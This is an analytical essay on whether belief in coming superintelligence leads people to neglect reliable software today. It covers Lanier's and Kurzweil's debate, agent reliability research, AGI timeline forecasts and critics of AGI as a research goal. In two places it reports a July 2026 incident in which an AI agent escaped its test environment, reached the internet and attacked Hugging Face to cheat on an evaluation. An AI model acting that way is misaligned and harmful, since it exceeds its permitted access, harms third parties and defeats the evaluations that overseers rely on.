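# Does a focus on far-future AI come at the expense of reliable software today?

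## The question and the terms it needs

Every large program contains faults that its makers know about, and someone has to decide which to repair. Critics have long suspected that belief in the coming of superintelligence distorts those decisions. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made the charge in an essay in 2000, and others have since extended it from programmers' habits to politics and budgets. The general charge, called the diversion claim here, is that a focus on far-future AI makes present software less reliable than it would otherwise be. Some people reject this claim outright, while others accept some of it but think the focus is worth the lost reliability.

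Suppose a team maintains a hospital's booking system and knows that it occasionally gives two patients the same appointment. A proper repair would take perhaps three months, because it means rewriting a part of the program that nobody there understands well. The manager expects that within a year or so an AI will do the rewriting in an afternoon, so the fault stays on the list and the clerks sort out the double bookings by phone. Whether that decision is sensible or lazy depends on whether the AI comes and what happens to the patients in the meantime. It also depends on whether the team would have repaired the fault without the prospect of AI, which is easier to forget. If the hospital never had three months of engineering to spare, the manager's belief about AI changed only the reason given for leaving the fault alone.

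The hospital is invented, and documented cases of exactly this kind seem to be rare, but software builders openly describe something close to it. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, described the company's approach in *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, an interview for the startup investor Y Combinator. He said, "We build for the model six months from now." He advised founders to look for the thing that models still do badly and wait for them to get good at it. According to *All insights*, a listener's notes on the same interview, Cherny described a constant choice between engineering work that adds perhaps 10 to 20% to what a model can do and waiting for the next model. Engineers from the finance company Ramp explain in a *Q&A* with Anthropic why they too refuse to build for today's model.

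These remarks concern tasks at which current models are weak, which is very different from a known bug in a product that people already depend on. Cherny's bet also proved right. Claude Code wrote perhaps 10% of Cherny's code when it first went on general release, and it later became good at coding. Still, the habit of mind is the same as the hospital manager's, and it is respectable enough in the industry that people recommend it in public.

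### What might be diverted, and by whom

The hospital manager diverts engineering effort. Public and political attention might also be diverted, and so might money, but one can shift without the other. For example, a minister can talk about superintelligence all year while the ministry's software budget stays the same.

Attention is the easiest to see. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, observed that superintelligence was moving from corners of Silicon Valley into high-level policy talk. Its examples were the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who spoke of the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting the heads of AI companies, and President Biden, who described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could overtake human thinking. These examples don't show whether such talk pushes anything else out. The distraction hypothesis is the narrower claim that talk of AI catastrophe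 lowers people's concern about present harms. Whether it is true doesn't settle whether software is getting worse, because concern could fall without affecting code, and engineers could neglect bugs for other reasons.

It also matters whose focus is at issue, because critics often lump together two groups that want opposite things.

One group expects superintelligence and is racing to build it. Its business is capability work, the research and spending that aim to make AI systems more powerful. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027* that by April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. AGI is AI that matches humans across most mental work, though every definition of it is disputed. By July 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman was thinking about what comes after superintelligence,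 and he told Fortune (2026) that this was the first time in over a decade that "the next thing" had come to mind.

The other group is afraid of much stronger future AI. Its members do long-term safety research, which aims to keep such AI from causing catastrophe, or they argue for slowing down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who write for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, are a clear example. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers very soon, and so conclude that an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, is "incredibly urgent". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, complain that some of the industry's strongest critics share its picture of an all-powerful superintelligence. That seems fair as a remark about forecasts, but it would be a mistake to apply it to budgets,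 because the two groups have very unequal amounts of money and want different things done.

The diversion claim can hold for one group or resource and fail for another. If an AI company moves twenty engineers from fixing a product's bugs to training the next model, that is a diversion of effort by builders. A safety researcher who studies whether a model might deceive its makers probably would never have repaired a hospital's booking system, and the grant that pays for the research probably would never have gone to a hospital. But the same researcher's warnings may well take up a morning that a parliamentary committee had planned to spend on failing public software. Anyone who blames "the superintelligence crowd" for a lack of reliable software needs to specify which people and which resource they mean.

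Some events are both present problems and examples of what people fear from future AI. Fortune reported that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. The attack was a security failure with an immediate victim, but it was also the sort of thing that people who fear superintelligence had been warning about, so work to prevent a repeat addresses both concerns.

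### Reliability, in ordinary software and in AI

Reliability is how dependably software does its job under the conditions in which people use it. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a more formal definition from an international standard in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), under which an item is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given period and under given conditions. NIST distinguishes reliability from accuracy, which is closeness to the true value, and from robustness, which is the ability to keep performing well across varied circumstances. For example, a navigation program that computes perfect routes but crashes every hour is accurate but unreliable.

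The words "under given conditions" matter in that definition because a program can run for years without trouble and still contain a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The program is reliable only until an attacker finds the flaw. The maker then has to issue a patch, a change to released software that repairs a flaw, and rely on users to install it.

Ordinary programs mostly do the same thing when given the same input, so an engineer who can reproduce a failure can usually find the cause. But an AI product can succeed at a request in the morning and fail at the same request in the afternoon. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) into four parts. Consistency is whether repeated runs give similar results.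 Robustness is whether the agent still performs well when a tool breaks or an instruction is reworded. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how bad the damage is when it fails. They left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters.

To measure consistency, they ran each task five times and took the share of successes, p. Each task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because they wanted to measure consistency separately from ability.

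Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Where they could, they turned off the setting that makes a model's answers random, but results still varied. Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the more open-ended tasks. Most models coped well with failing tools, but many still had trouble when someone rephrased the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

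This evidence is useful, but it covers only two benchmarks and one way of running the agents on each, and it uses "reliability" in a special sense. An agent that fails every time is unreliable by NIST's definition, because it does not perform as required, yet it gets a perfect consistency score. If it improves to four successes out of five, that score falls. AI products have therefore probably become more dependable for their users, in the everyday sense, than "small improvements in reliability" suggests. The finding is still relevant to the hospital, because the tool its manager is waiting for is itself one of these inconsistent products. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably may be a fine assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

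### Technical debt and crowding out

Technical debt is the name for shortcuts in code that save time now but make later changes or repairs harder. For example, a shop that types its sales-tax rate into forty places in a program has to find all forty when the rate changes. Such debt builds up for ordinary reasons, and did so long before anyone could blame AI. Carruthers (2026), in *AI and the chickens of technical debt*, writes that years of debt "that management ignored" are now coming due, and that AI let the trouble in. This is one writer's opinion, but it offers a rival explanation for bad software, which is that managers neglected their systems for reasons unrelated to hopes for superintelligence.

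Crowding out means that one use of money or attention reduces another, compared with what would have happened without it. If a firm moves two of its ten maintenance engineers to an AI project and the repair queue grows, the project has crowded out repairs. If the firm instead hires two new people for the project and the ten keep doing maintenance as before, the project has crowded out nothing, however much the new people cost. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI spending. A huge AI budget alongside a bad payroll system is therefore weak evidence of crowding out, since the payroll system may have been just as bad without that budget.

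### How far off is "far-future" AI?

When Lanier wrote, even most people who believed in superintelligence thought it was a distant prospect. In December 2026, people disagree about when it will arrive and, to some extent, about what the word means. President Trump has started using "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, which Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. That usage includes the AI people already have on their phones. The forecasts below concern superintelligence in the older sense, or milestones on the way to it.

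Forecasts have moved quickly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reported that experts were far from a consensus, and cited a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress much. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nine days later, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

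People at the AI Futures Project changed their minds mainly because of one measurement by METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. Their extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly finds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But Cotra, who works at METR, starts from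 the same METR report, so the two forecasts are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. That evidence concerns a single company, and Lifland and colleagues say that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that these would overturn the main conclusion.

Other forecasters expect AGI much later. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of AI experts gave a median 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, said 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel had to agree that it existed. The panel also answered in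 April and May, before METR's report. It may have been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

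Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they call AI transformative. Unlike the fast forecasters, they think people and organisations will change slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. An AI able to rewrite the hospital's booking system might exist in 2027, but the hospital would still have to buy it, test it and persuade somebody to sign off on the result.

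Serious estimates thus run from next year to the middle of the century and beyond. Critics who call superintelligence "speculative", and infer that preparing for it takes effort away from real problems, assume part of what they need to show. If Lifland and colleagues are right, superintelligence will arrive before many hospitals sign their next software contract. The hospital manager makes the opposite assumption and treats a forecast date as certain.

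### Where the positions part

The disagreement has four parts. The first is why people tolerate known flaws in software. Belief in coming AI may be the cause, or it may only be a newer excuse for flaws that come from deadlines, cost and neglect. The second is when it is rational to wait for a better tool, which depends on how much harm a flaw does each month and how many months the tool will take. The third is whether the attention and money that go to superintelligence would otherwise have gone to fixing present faults. The fourth is whether work on advanced AI improves present software by finding and fixing flaws faster than it adds new ones.

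## Jaron Lanier's argument that belief in AI excuses bad software, and Ray Kurzweil's reply

Jaron Lanier, who coined the term "virtual reality", was leading a research project in that field when he wrote *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), an essay for the website Edge. In it he attacked six of his colleagues' beliefs, which he called "cybernetic totalism". One is that people are nothing more than patterns of information, and another is that faster chips will make computers qualitatively better as well as faster. The most dramatic is that computers will soon, perhaps around 2020, become so intelligent that human life ends or changes beyond recognition. Lanier called the essay half a manifesto because the missing half would have praised computer culture, which he still loved.

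Much of the essay concerns consciousness and Darwin. The argument about software is short, but Lanier called it his primary objection to the expectation that machines will become smart. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Superintelligence is supposed to arrive when computers design better computers, which then design better ones still. Somebody has to write the software that starts this off.
2. People have shown no sign of being able to write such software.
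3. Believers therefore expect computers to become smart on their own somehow, and to write their own software.
4. People who expect this have their minds on the future and are "willing to accept obvious flaws in present software".
5. So the software they produce now is worse than it needs to be.

Lanier doesn't spell out why someone who expects smart computers would tolerate flaws today. Harvey Blume, who reviewed the essay for The American Prospect (2001), supplied a reason: if computers will soon write and debug their own code, nobody needs to bother about elegance now. The hospital manager reasons the same way about the double bookings.

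Lanier also had a second mechanism in mind, which most of his examples illustrate. He thought that programmers who dream of intelligent machines add features that make a program act intelligent, whether or not anyone wants them. A company could fix every bug that customers report and still ship an assistant that infuriates them.

### Credit scores and Microsoft Word

In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed, a human judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Lanier pointed out that a machine could pass either because it had become smarter or because the judge had become stupider. He thought people lose small versions of this test every day, whenever they put up with a stupid program.

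Lanier wrote that Americans borrow money they don't need because the programs that compute credit ratings reward a record of borrowing. This makes the borrowers look creditworthy and the program look perceptive. His other main example was Microsoft Word, which guessed what people meant to type. When he tried to shorten "tele-immersion", the name of his project, to "tele-i", Word kept capitalizing the i. No Microsoft engineer he had met could switch such features off completely on his computer. In an interview for Cave's magazine profile *Artificial Stupidity*, he said the features existed "not because developers think people want them" but because the idea of autonomous computers had got into developers' heads.

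The credit example is weak. A borrower who thinks the scoring program is idiotic has as much reason to please it as one who admires it, because the bank will go by the score either way. The bank's power explains the borrowing even if nobody believes in AI. Word is a better example, since somebody at Microsoft chose to have it make guesses the user hadn't asked for. But Lanier was also annoyed by browsers that complete a web address after three letters, a feature most people would probably miss. A programmer might have added it simply because typing addresses is tedious.

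### The laptop that took all night

Lanier stated Moore's Law as a doubling, roughly every year and a half, of the computing speed available at a given price. He thought it made researchers complacent, because they expected exponential growth to eventually solve every problem, including that of writing good software. As a counterexample, he described indexing the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. Around 1990, this took about an hour. By 2000, he had a far faster laptop but had to leave the indexing to run overnight.

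If computer speed doubles every 18 months, computers become about 100 times as fast in ten years. If "overnight" means eight hours, a machine 100 times as fast took eight times as long, so the job was in effect about 800 times as big.

Lanier had several explanations. Bigger disks hold more files, and many procedures need much more than twice the work for twice the data. For example, a program that compares every file with every other makes about 5,000 comparisons for 100 files and about 500,000 for 1,000 files. That is a hundred times the work for ten times the files, so a computer ten times as fast would still take ten times as long. Disk capacity also grew faster than the speed of the connections to disks. If a disk holds 100 times as much but the computer can read it only 12 times as fast, reading everything takes about eight times as long, which alone would turn a one-hour job into an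 overnight one, however fast the processor is.

This is a good argument against expecting faster chips alone to fix software. It is poor evidence that software had got worse, because the second laptop held far more data and presumably had far more to index. It also doesn't show that belief in AI was to blame, since a programmer who had never heard of superintelligence would have faced the same slow disk.

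Lanier most often explained bad software by its brittleness, meaning that it "breaks before it bends". A chair with a loose screw wobbles but usually holds, while a program with one wrong character in a million may not run, or may run for years and then fail on a particular date. Each part of a large program depends on the other parts following an exact format, so changing one part can mean changing everything that relies on it, and companies keep old code long after they would like to get rid of it. Lanier also blamed programmers for saving time in ways that make more work for whoever handles the code next, a problem also known as technical debt. He thought they had little choice, because rapid hardware progress kept pushing companies to release new versions.

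Lanier left open whether brittleness comes from human error or from the nature of software. He predicted that if software stayed mediocre while hardware kept improving, looking after computers would eventually occupy almost everyone alive, on "a planet of helpdesks". He also thought bad software was humanity's best protection against the disasters others feared, and joked that a Windows crash would stop the robots just as they were about to take over.

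### The first replies

In a discussion of the essay on Edge's forum, the Reality Club, the technology historian George Dyson addressed the point about software most directly. McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, reproduced much of his reply. Dyson recalled that in the 1950s, when hardware was unreliable, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Dyson held that bad code on good hardware is equivalent to good code on bad hardware. He welcomed the mess of crashing programs and outdated operating systems because he thought it was pushing computing towards methods that tolerate faults, as molecular biology does.

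A simple way to build a reliable system from unreliable parts is to take the majority answer. If three components each give a wrong answer one time in ten, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong less than three times in a hundred. But three copies of the same faulty program all make the same mistake on the same input, so taking the majority doesn't help. It is therefore doubtful that bad code is equivalent to bad hardware, as Dyson suggests. The broader idea that software should survive errors rather than have none is a good one, and Lanier later came to a similar view.

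The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of the essay's targets, asked whether the believers were hopelessly wrong or dangerous because they might succeed. As McCarty quotes him, Dennett thought the best reading combined the two, in that the believers are wrong but people who take them seriously will end up building something else that is bad. This fits the software argument well, since superintelligence would never come but everybody would get software with flaws like Word's capital i.

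Other respondents defended the philosophy. Cave reports that Rodney Brooks, who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, urged Lanier to give up the idea that people are fundamentally different from machines. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, found that imagining almost anything as computer code yielded new insights. In these remarks, neither man addresses whether believers write worse programs.

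### Kurzweil's defence of software

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and one of the forecasters Lanier had named, replied at length in *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001). He attributed Lanier's view to "engineer's pessimism", a colleague's phrase. He thought people absorbed in today's difficulties miss how fast their own field is moving. For example, in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many scoffed at a plan to finish the rest in 15 years.

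Kurzweil argued that complex software need not be fragile, and he pointed to programs that land aircraft or monitor patients in critical care. He quoted Lanier's statement that getting computers to do complex tasks without crashes or security breaches is "essentially impossible", but left out the next sentence, in which Lanier says that people can approximate the goal at great expense. Landing software is presumably very expensive, so it doesn't refute Lanier. It does suggest that reliability depends on how much money and care go into a program, which makes it harder to blame bad software on belief in AI.

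Lanier had complained that computers took longer to react to a keypress than they had 15 years earlier. Kurzweil replied that software always runs close to the limit of the machine because users keep demanding more functions, and he invited Lanier to try doing modern work on a 15-year-old computer. His reply is also a fair answer to the laptop story, but it doesn't address the example of the capital i.

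Kurzweil also gave figures for speech-recognition software. In 1985 it cost $5,000, recognized 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001 a $50 package recognized 100,000 words and needed five minutes of training, so the price per word had fallen 10,000-fold. Some of the improvement must have come from hardware, however, because the newer program ran on a much faster computer.

Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, a figure that is easier to separate from improvements in chips. He said that his teams of three or four people achieved in a few months what would have taken a dozen or more people a year or more 25 years earlier. Twelve people working for a year make 144 person-months, and three and a half people working for three months make 10.5, so productivity rose about 14-fold. That is 3.8 doublings in 25 years, or one every 6.6 years.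 Because "a few months" is vague, the doubling time could be as low as five and a half years (three people for two months) or as high as eight (four people for four months), which is consistent with his estimate of six.

The example is still one man's recollection of his own teams. It also measures how quickly people build programs, and a team that works 14 times as fast may produce software that fails just as often. Kurzweil's numbers support a good part of Lanier's complaint. He put the doubling time for hardware at about one year. Over 25 years, doubling every six years gives an 18-fold gain, while doubling every year gives one of more than 30 million-fold.

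In his *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Lanier had already objected that computers were getting bigger and faster without computer science improving at the same pace. He suspected Kurzweil of choosing data points that fit his curves. A pessimist, he wrote, could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and then some failed Mars missions to show that space exploration was petering out. Kurzweil answered that his curves became clearer as he added points, and asked whether Lanier could imagine a calculating device from 1901 that beat those of 2001 on price and performance. That seems decisive for hardware, but software quality has no equally simple measure, and Kurzweil didn't offer one.

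Kurzweil's most far-sighted argument was that software can grow more complex without the brittleness of hand-written logic if it uses methods that organise themselves from examples. He worked on pattern recognition, where engineers use such methods, including neural networks. If a programmer writes a junk mail filter that blocks the words "free money", a sender can defeat it by typing "fr3e money". A filter that has learned from thousands of messages weighs many clues at once, so one odd spelling changes its score only a little. Kurzweil expected to learn how to build intelligence mainly by reverse-engineering the brain, and thought that software to match the brain would take until around 2030.

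Lanier soon moved closer to this view than either man's rhetoric suggests. In *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality* (2003), he traced software's brittleness to protocols, the exact codes by which the parts of a program exchange information. He proposed that the parts should instead recognise each other as patterns, much as a face-tracking program finds the corner of an eye. Such a system would constantly make and correct small errors. He preferred a computer that is almost completely reliable almost all the time to one that is perfect in theory but crashes in practice.

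### From bad software to bad science

Lanier returned to the subject in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), after Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned that AI might threaten humanity. He separated the techniques of AI, such as face recognition, which he liked and had worked on, from the "mythology" that they are steps towards a superior being. He blamed the mythology for the harm, and he thought the people who were terrified by it were just as confused as the enthusiasts. In 2000 he had mainly blamed enthusiasts who wrote software. Now he also blamed people who feared AI, and he thought the harm extended to engineering, science and the economy.

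The harm to engineering begins with users, who tend to go along with a program's predictions of what they like. Lanier gave the example of Netflix, whose recommendations distracted customers from how little it had to stream. He added that once such systems have steered most people's choices, those choices no longer show what people would have wanted otherwise, so nobody can tell whether the recommendations are any good. That last claim is too strong, because a company can withhold recommendations from a random group of customers and compare the results. But customers never see those results, so his worry about what users accept still stands.

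Lanier argued that scientists who pretend to understand the brain before they do will mislead younger colleagues and misdirect public money. He cited Europe's Human Brain Project. He also blamed the mythology around AI for cycles of overpromising that end in "AI winters", when funding dries up.

Lanier thought the problem became serious when it caused economic harm. Translation programs worked by matching phrases against the work of millions of human translators, and companies had to gather new examples every day because slang and current events kept changing. If people think of the program as an independent intelligence, they forget the translators, and the translators go unpaid. This is mainly a complaint about wages. It bears on reliability only if good examples eventually run out, which Lanier implied when he called the arrangement unsustainable.

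Lanier also made an early version of the distraction hypothesis. He said that if cheap drones started killing people, society would have to deal with the drones whether teenagers or an AI directed them, and that talk about the AI was "a massive misdirection". Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, was among those who replied on Edge. Events have since weakened Lanier's argument, as the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 needed only internet access and no drone.

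### What happened to the predictions

Computers now write software, so Lanier was wrong on this point. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. At Anthropic, the AI model Claude writes more than 80% of new production code, according to Ghosh (2026), in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*.

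Surveys of programmers give lower figures. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, in which 90% of developers used coding agents every week. EconoTimes cites a survey by the company Sonar, in which 1,149 respondents estimated the share at 42% for 2025, including code that AI had significantly helped write. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but it is plainly large.

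Lanier also doubted that computers would become smart enough to design their successors, but they have begun to help design them. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports Anthropic's own measure of how much of its research Claude directs.

Lanier's forecast was conditional. He saw no evidence that Moore's Law could outrun the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and such achievements came. But they were fairly close to something he had mocked, the idea of computers becoming smart on their own. Engineers wrote a training procedure, gave it vast amounts of text and code, and let the model adjust itself, rather than writing out the rules for how it should program. His later point about translators also applies to coding models, because they learned from code that people had written, mostly without being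 paid for that use.

Kurzweil was right about self-organising methods but mostly wrong about the brain, since today's coding models do not copy its several hundred regions. He was perhaps half right about brittleness. A coding model can handle a misspelt request that would have stopped an older program, but Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a request still causes errors in many agents. Lanier had warned in 2003 that systems which guess at patterns would make "different kinds of errors". The models also write ordinary code, in which one wrong character can still break the whole program.

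Lanier's mistake about what computers could do doesn't refute his claim about how believers behave, because people can be right that a tool is coming and still neglect their users until it arrives. A programmer who left a fault alone in 2000 because AI would one day fix it may have been right about the AI, but users would have had the fault for about 25 years. The mistake does change the size of the loss. Lanier thought believers were sacrificing present quality to "a fantasy world that might never appear", in which case users would gain nothing from the sacrifice. If the tool does appear, they go without better software only until then.

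### Cause or coincidence

Lanier offered little evidence that belief in AI made software bad. He knew many of the believers personally, and almost everyone he asked about Word's guesses hated the feature. This supports his claims that many people around him expected superintelligence and that much software was bad, but it doesn't connect them. He named no programmer who had left a fault for a future AI to repair, and he described no discussion at Microsoft about why Word should guess. To show a cause, he would have needed a comparison, such as one between believers and sceptics working to the same deadlines. His essay also lists other causes, from slow disks to rushed schedules, that would be enough to produce bad software even if nobody had heard of AI.

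In *The Second Coming*, another manifesto that Edge published in 2000, the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter also complained that people put up with bad computer products, working around the defects instead of demanding repairs. But he blamed a lack of faith, writing that people accept bad products because "we don't believe in technological change". He had no more data than Lanier did, and his essay shows how easily the same complaint can be attributed to the opposite cause.

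Lanier again called software brittle in Cato Unbound's *The Gory Antigora* (2006). The open-source programmer Eric Raymond answered there, in *Reply to Lanier* (2006), that making software robust was a difficult engineering problem that people had sometimes solved. He noted that Mac users had less trouble with brittle software, and warned against drawing large conclusions from "Microsoft's incompetence". If belief in AI were the main cause, it would have to be stronger at Microsoft than at Apple, and Lanier gave no reason to think it was.

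Lanier's own career doesn't fit his theory very well either. He told Cave that in his twenties he was sure he could cure software of its brittleness and spent a lot of time trying. He failed, but his optimism about what computers would become had made him work on the flaws rather than grow complacent about them.

Better evidence about motives came a quarter of a century later, from people who build software. Boris Cherny's advice to wait for better models is more direct than anything Lanier had in 2000. Cherny was openly saying that a weakness can be left to future AI, though he wasn't talking about known bugs.

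## Present-day critics who say the pursuit of general AI lowers engineering standards

Lanier's argument depended on what programmers believed, which is hard to observe. More recent critics mostly look at things anyone can read, such as a company's goals, its tests and what it means by "safety". They say the pursuit of AGI gives companies an excuse to put off repairs, sets goals too vague to test, and has replaced the methods of safety engineering with weaker ones. Nearly all of this concerns AI products, so even if the critics are right, they haven't shown that anyone neglects other software, such as booking systems or word processors.

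Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) made an early version of the case in *How AI Fails Us*. They objected that AI developers measure progress by whether a machine matches a person at some task. They saw little reason to pursue this goal and thought it would most likely produce "brittle technology" that replaces people instead of helping them. Video conferencing, by contrast, helps people talk to each other without imitating anything a person does. They preferred tools with a clear scope and known ways of failing, and praised AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

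AlphaFold is an awkward example for these critics because DeepMind built the specific tool they admired while pursuing a very general goal. Its motto was "Solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else". They did grant that DeepMind often avoided a single-minded focus on matching humans. Their paper is mainly about jobs and the concentration of power, and they predicted brittleness but did not test the prediction.

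### Excusing today's limits

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wrote in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have persistent faults, such as sometimes inventing facts. Companies say that AGI is close and will be a new kind of system without these faults. The institute argues that this promise lets companies dismiss the faults in their current products as temporary, and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects their citizens. It adds that people who sold earlier technical fixes at least had to explain how the technology would solve the problem, whereas promoters of AGI say only that everything will change.

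Most of the institute's examples have little to do with software quality. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that people aren't organised to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. Others reason that the government may not need to fund science if AGI will make great discoveries.

Two examples do concern software. One is the faults of language models. The other is that companies promise to cure cancer but demonstrate progress with tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, whose questions have definite answers. A hospital can't tell from a high score on such a test whether a model will summarise a patient's notes without making something up. But neither example describes a developer who put off fixing a known fault because AGI was coming. The institute shows that people make this excuse, but not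 that anyone has acted on it.

There is also a technical reason to wait for the next model. If a booking system allows double bookings, an engineer can find and change the lines of code responsible, but a trained neural network has no such lines. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) explained that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Developers can add filters or further training, but some faults may shrink only when a new model arrives. This makes waiting more defensible for the people who build the model, but it does not excuse selling the model for jobs in which the fault does harm.

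Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, worried about buyers who adopt AI too soon. If people keep hearing that today's AI is six to ten years from superhuman ability, they may assume it is already robust enough for modest jobs, including some for which it isn't. Companies then leave users to work out whether the software is safe enough for them. A hospital manager who makes this mistake might buy an unreliable AI scheduler, which could do more damage than keeping the old program. Salvaggio drew on conferences and policy meetings, so his evidence is about how people talk rather than what they buy.

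Some people who expect a great deal from AI also complain about its faults. *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, a roadmap from the AI company Conjecture, stresses AI's "transformative potential" and, in the same sentence, objects that people tolerate AI errors "that would be unacceptable in any other context".

### Goals too vague to test

OpenAI has publicly defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Its agreement with Microsoft reportedly defines AGI instead as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) cite both definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* and argue that the field should drop the goal. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. In three of them, a shared word can hide disagreement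 about aims ("illusion of consensus"), researchers can present choices about values as purely technical ("presuming value-neutrality"), and researchers can shut out people with relevant knowledge ("normalized exclusion"). The other three are more directly about engineering.

"Generality debt", a term modelled on technical debt, means relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions that somebody will eventually have to make. Suppose the hospital buys a general AI assistant "for paperwork". Because it can draft letters, summarise notes and convert doses, nobody decides which of these tasks it is for, who checks the results or how many mistakes are acceptable. A year later the staff depend on it for doses, and the hospital has to settle all these questions while the assistant is in use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also list eight things that "general" can mean, from performing many kinds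 of task to coping with data unlike the training data. A system can improve in one sense but not another, so engineers cannot yet measure whether it has become "more general".

In a "goal lottery", researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than merit. One example is the pursuit of top scores on popular benchmarks. High scores bring money and reputation, but they are a poor guide to performance in real use, partly because test questions leak into training data. Another example is that researchers neglected deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, for decades while the industry invested in expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules.

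Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take the second example as a warning against everyone following one agenda. It also supports their opponents' case, because expert systems had narrow, well-defined jobs, while deep learning led to general models that have overtaken many specialised programs. One such model, Claude, writes most of Anthropic's new production code. If researchers in the 1980s had all stuck to narrow systems, users would have worse software today.

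Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use "supercharging bad science" to mean that vague ideas about AGI aggravate weaknesses that AI research already has. For example, some researchers treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without establishing that the word means this when applied to people. Others present exploratory results as if they had confirmed a prediction. A team that makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of at least one. If it reports only that one, readers will mistake it for a discovery. These problems can arise without any mention of AGI, and the critics argue from examples, so it's hard to say how much worse AGI makes these problems.

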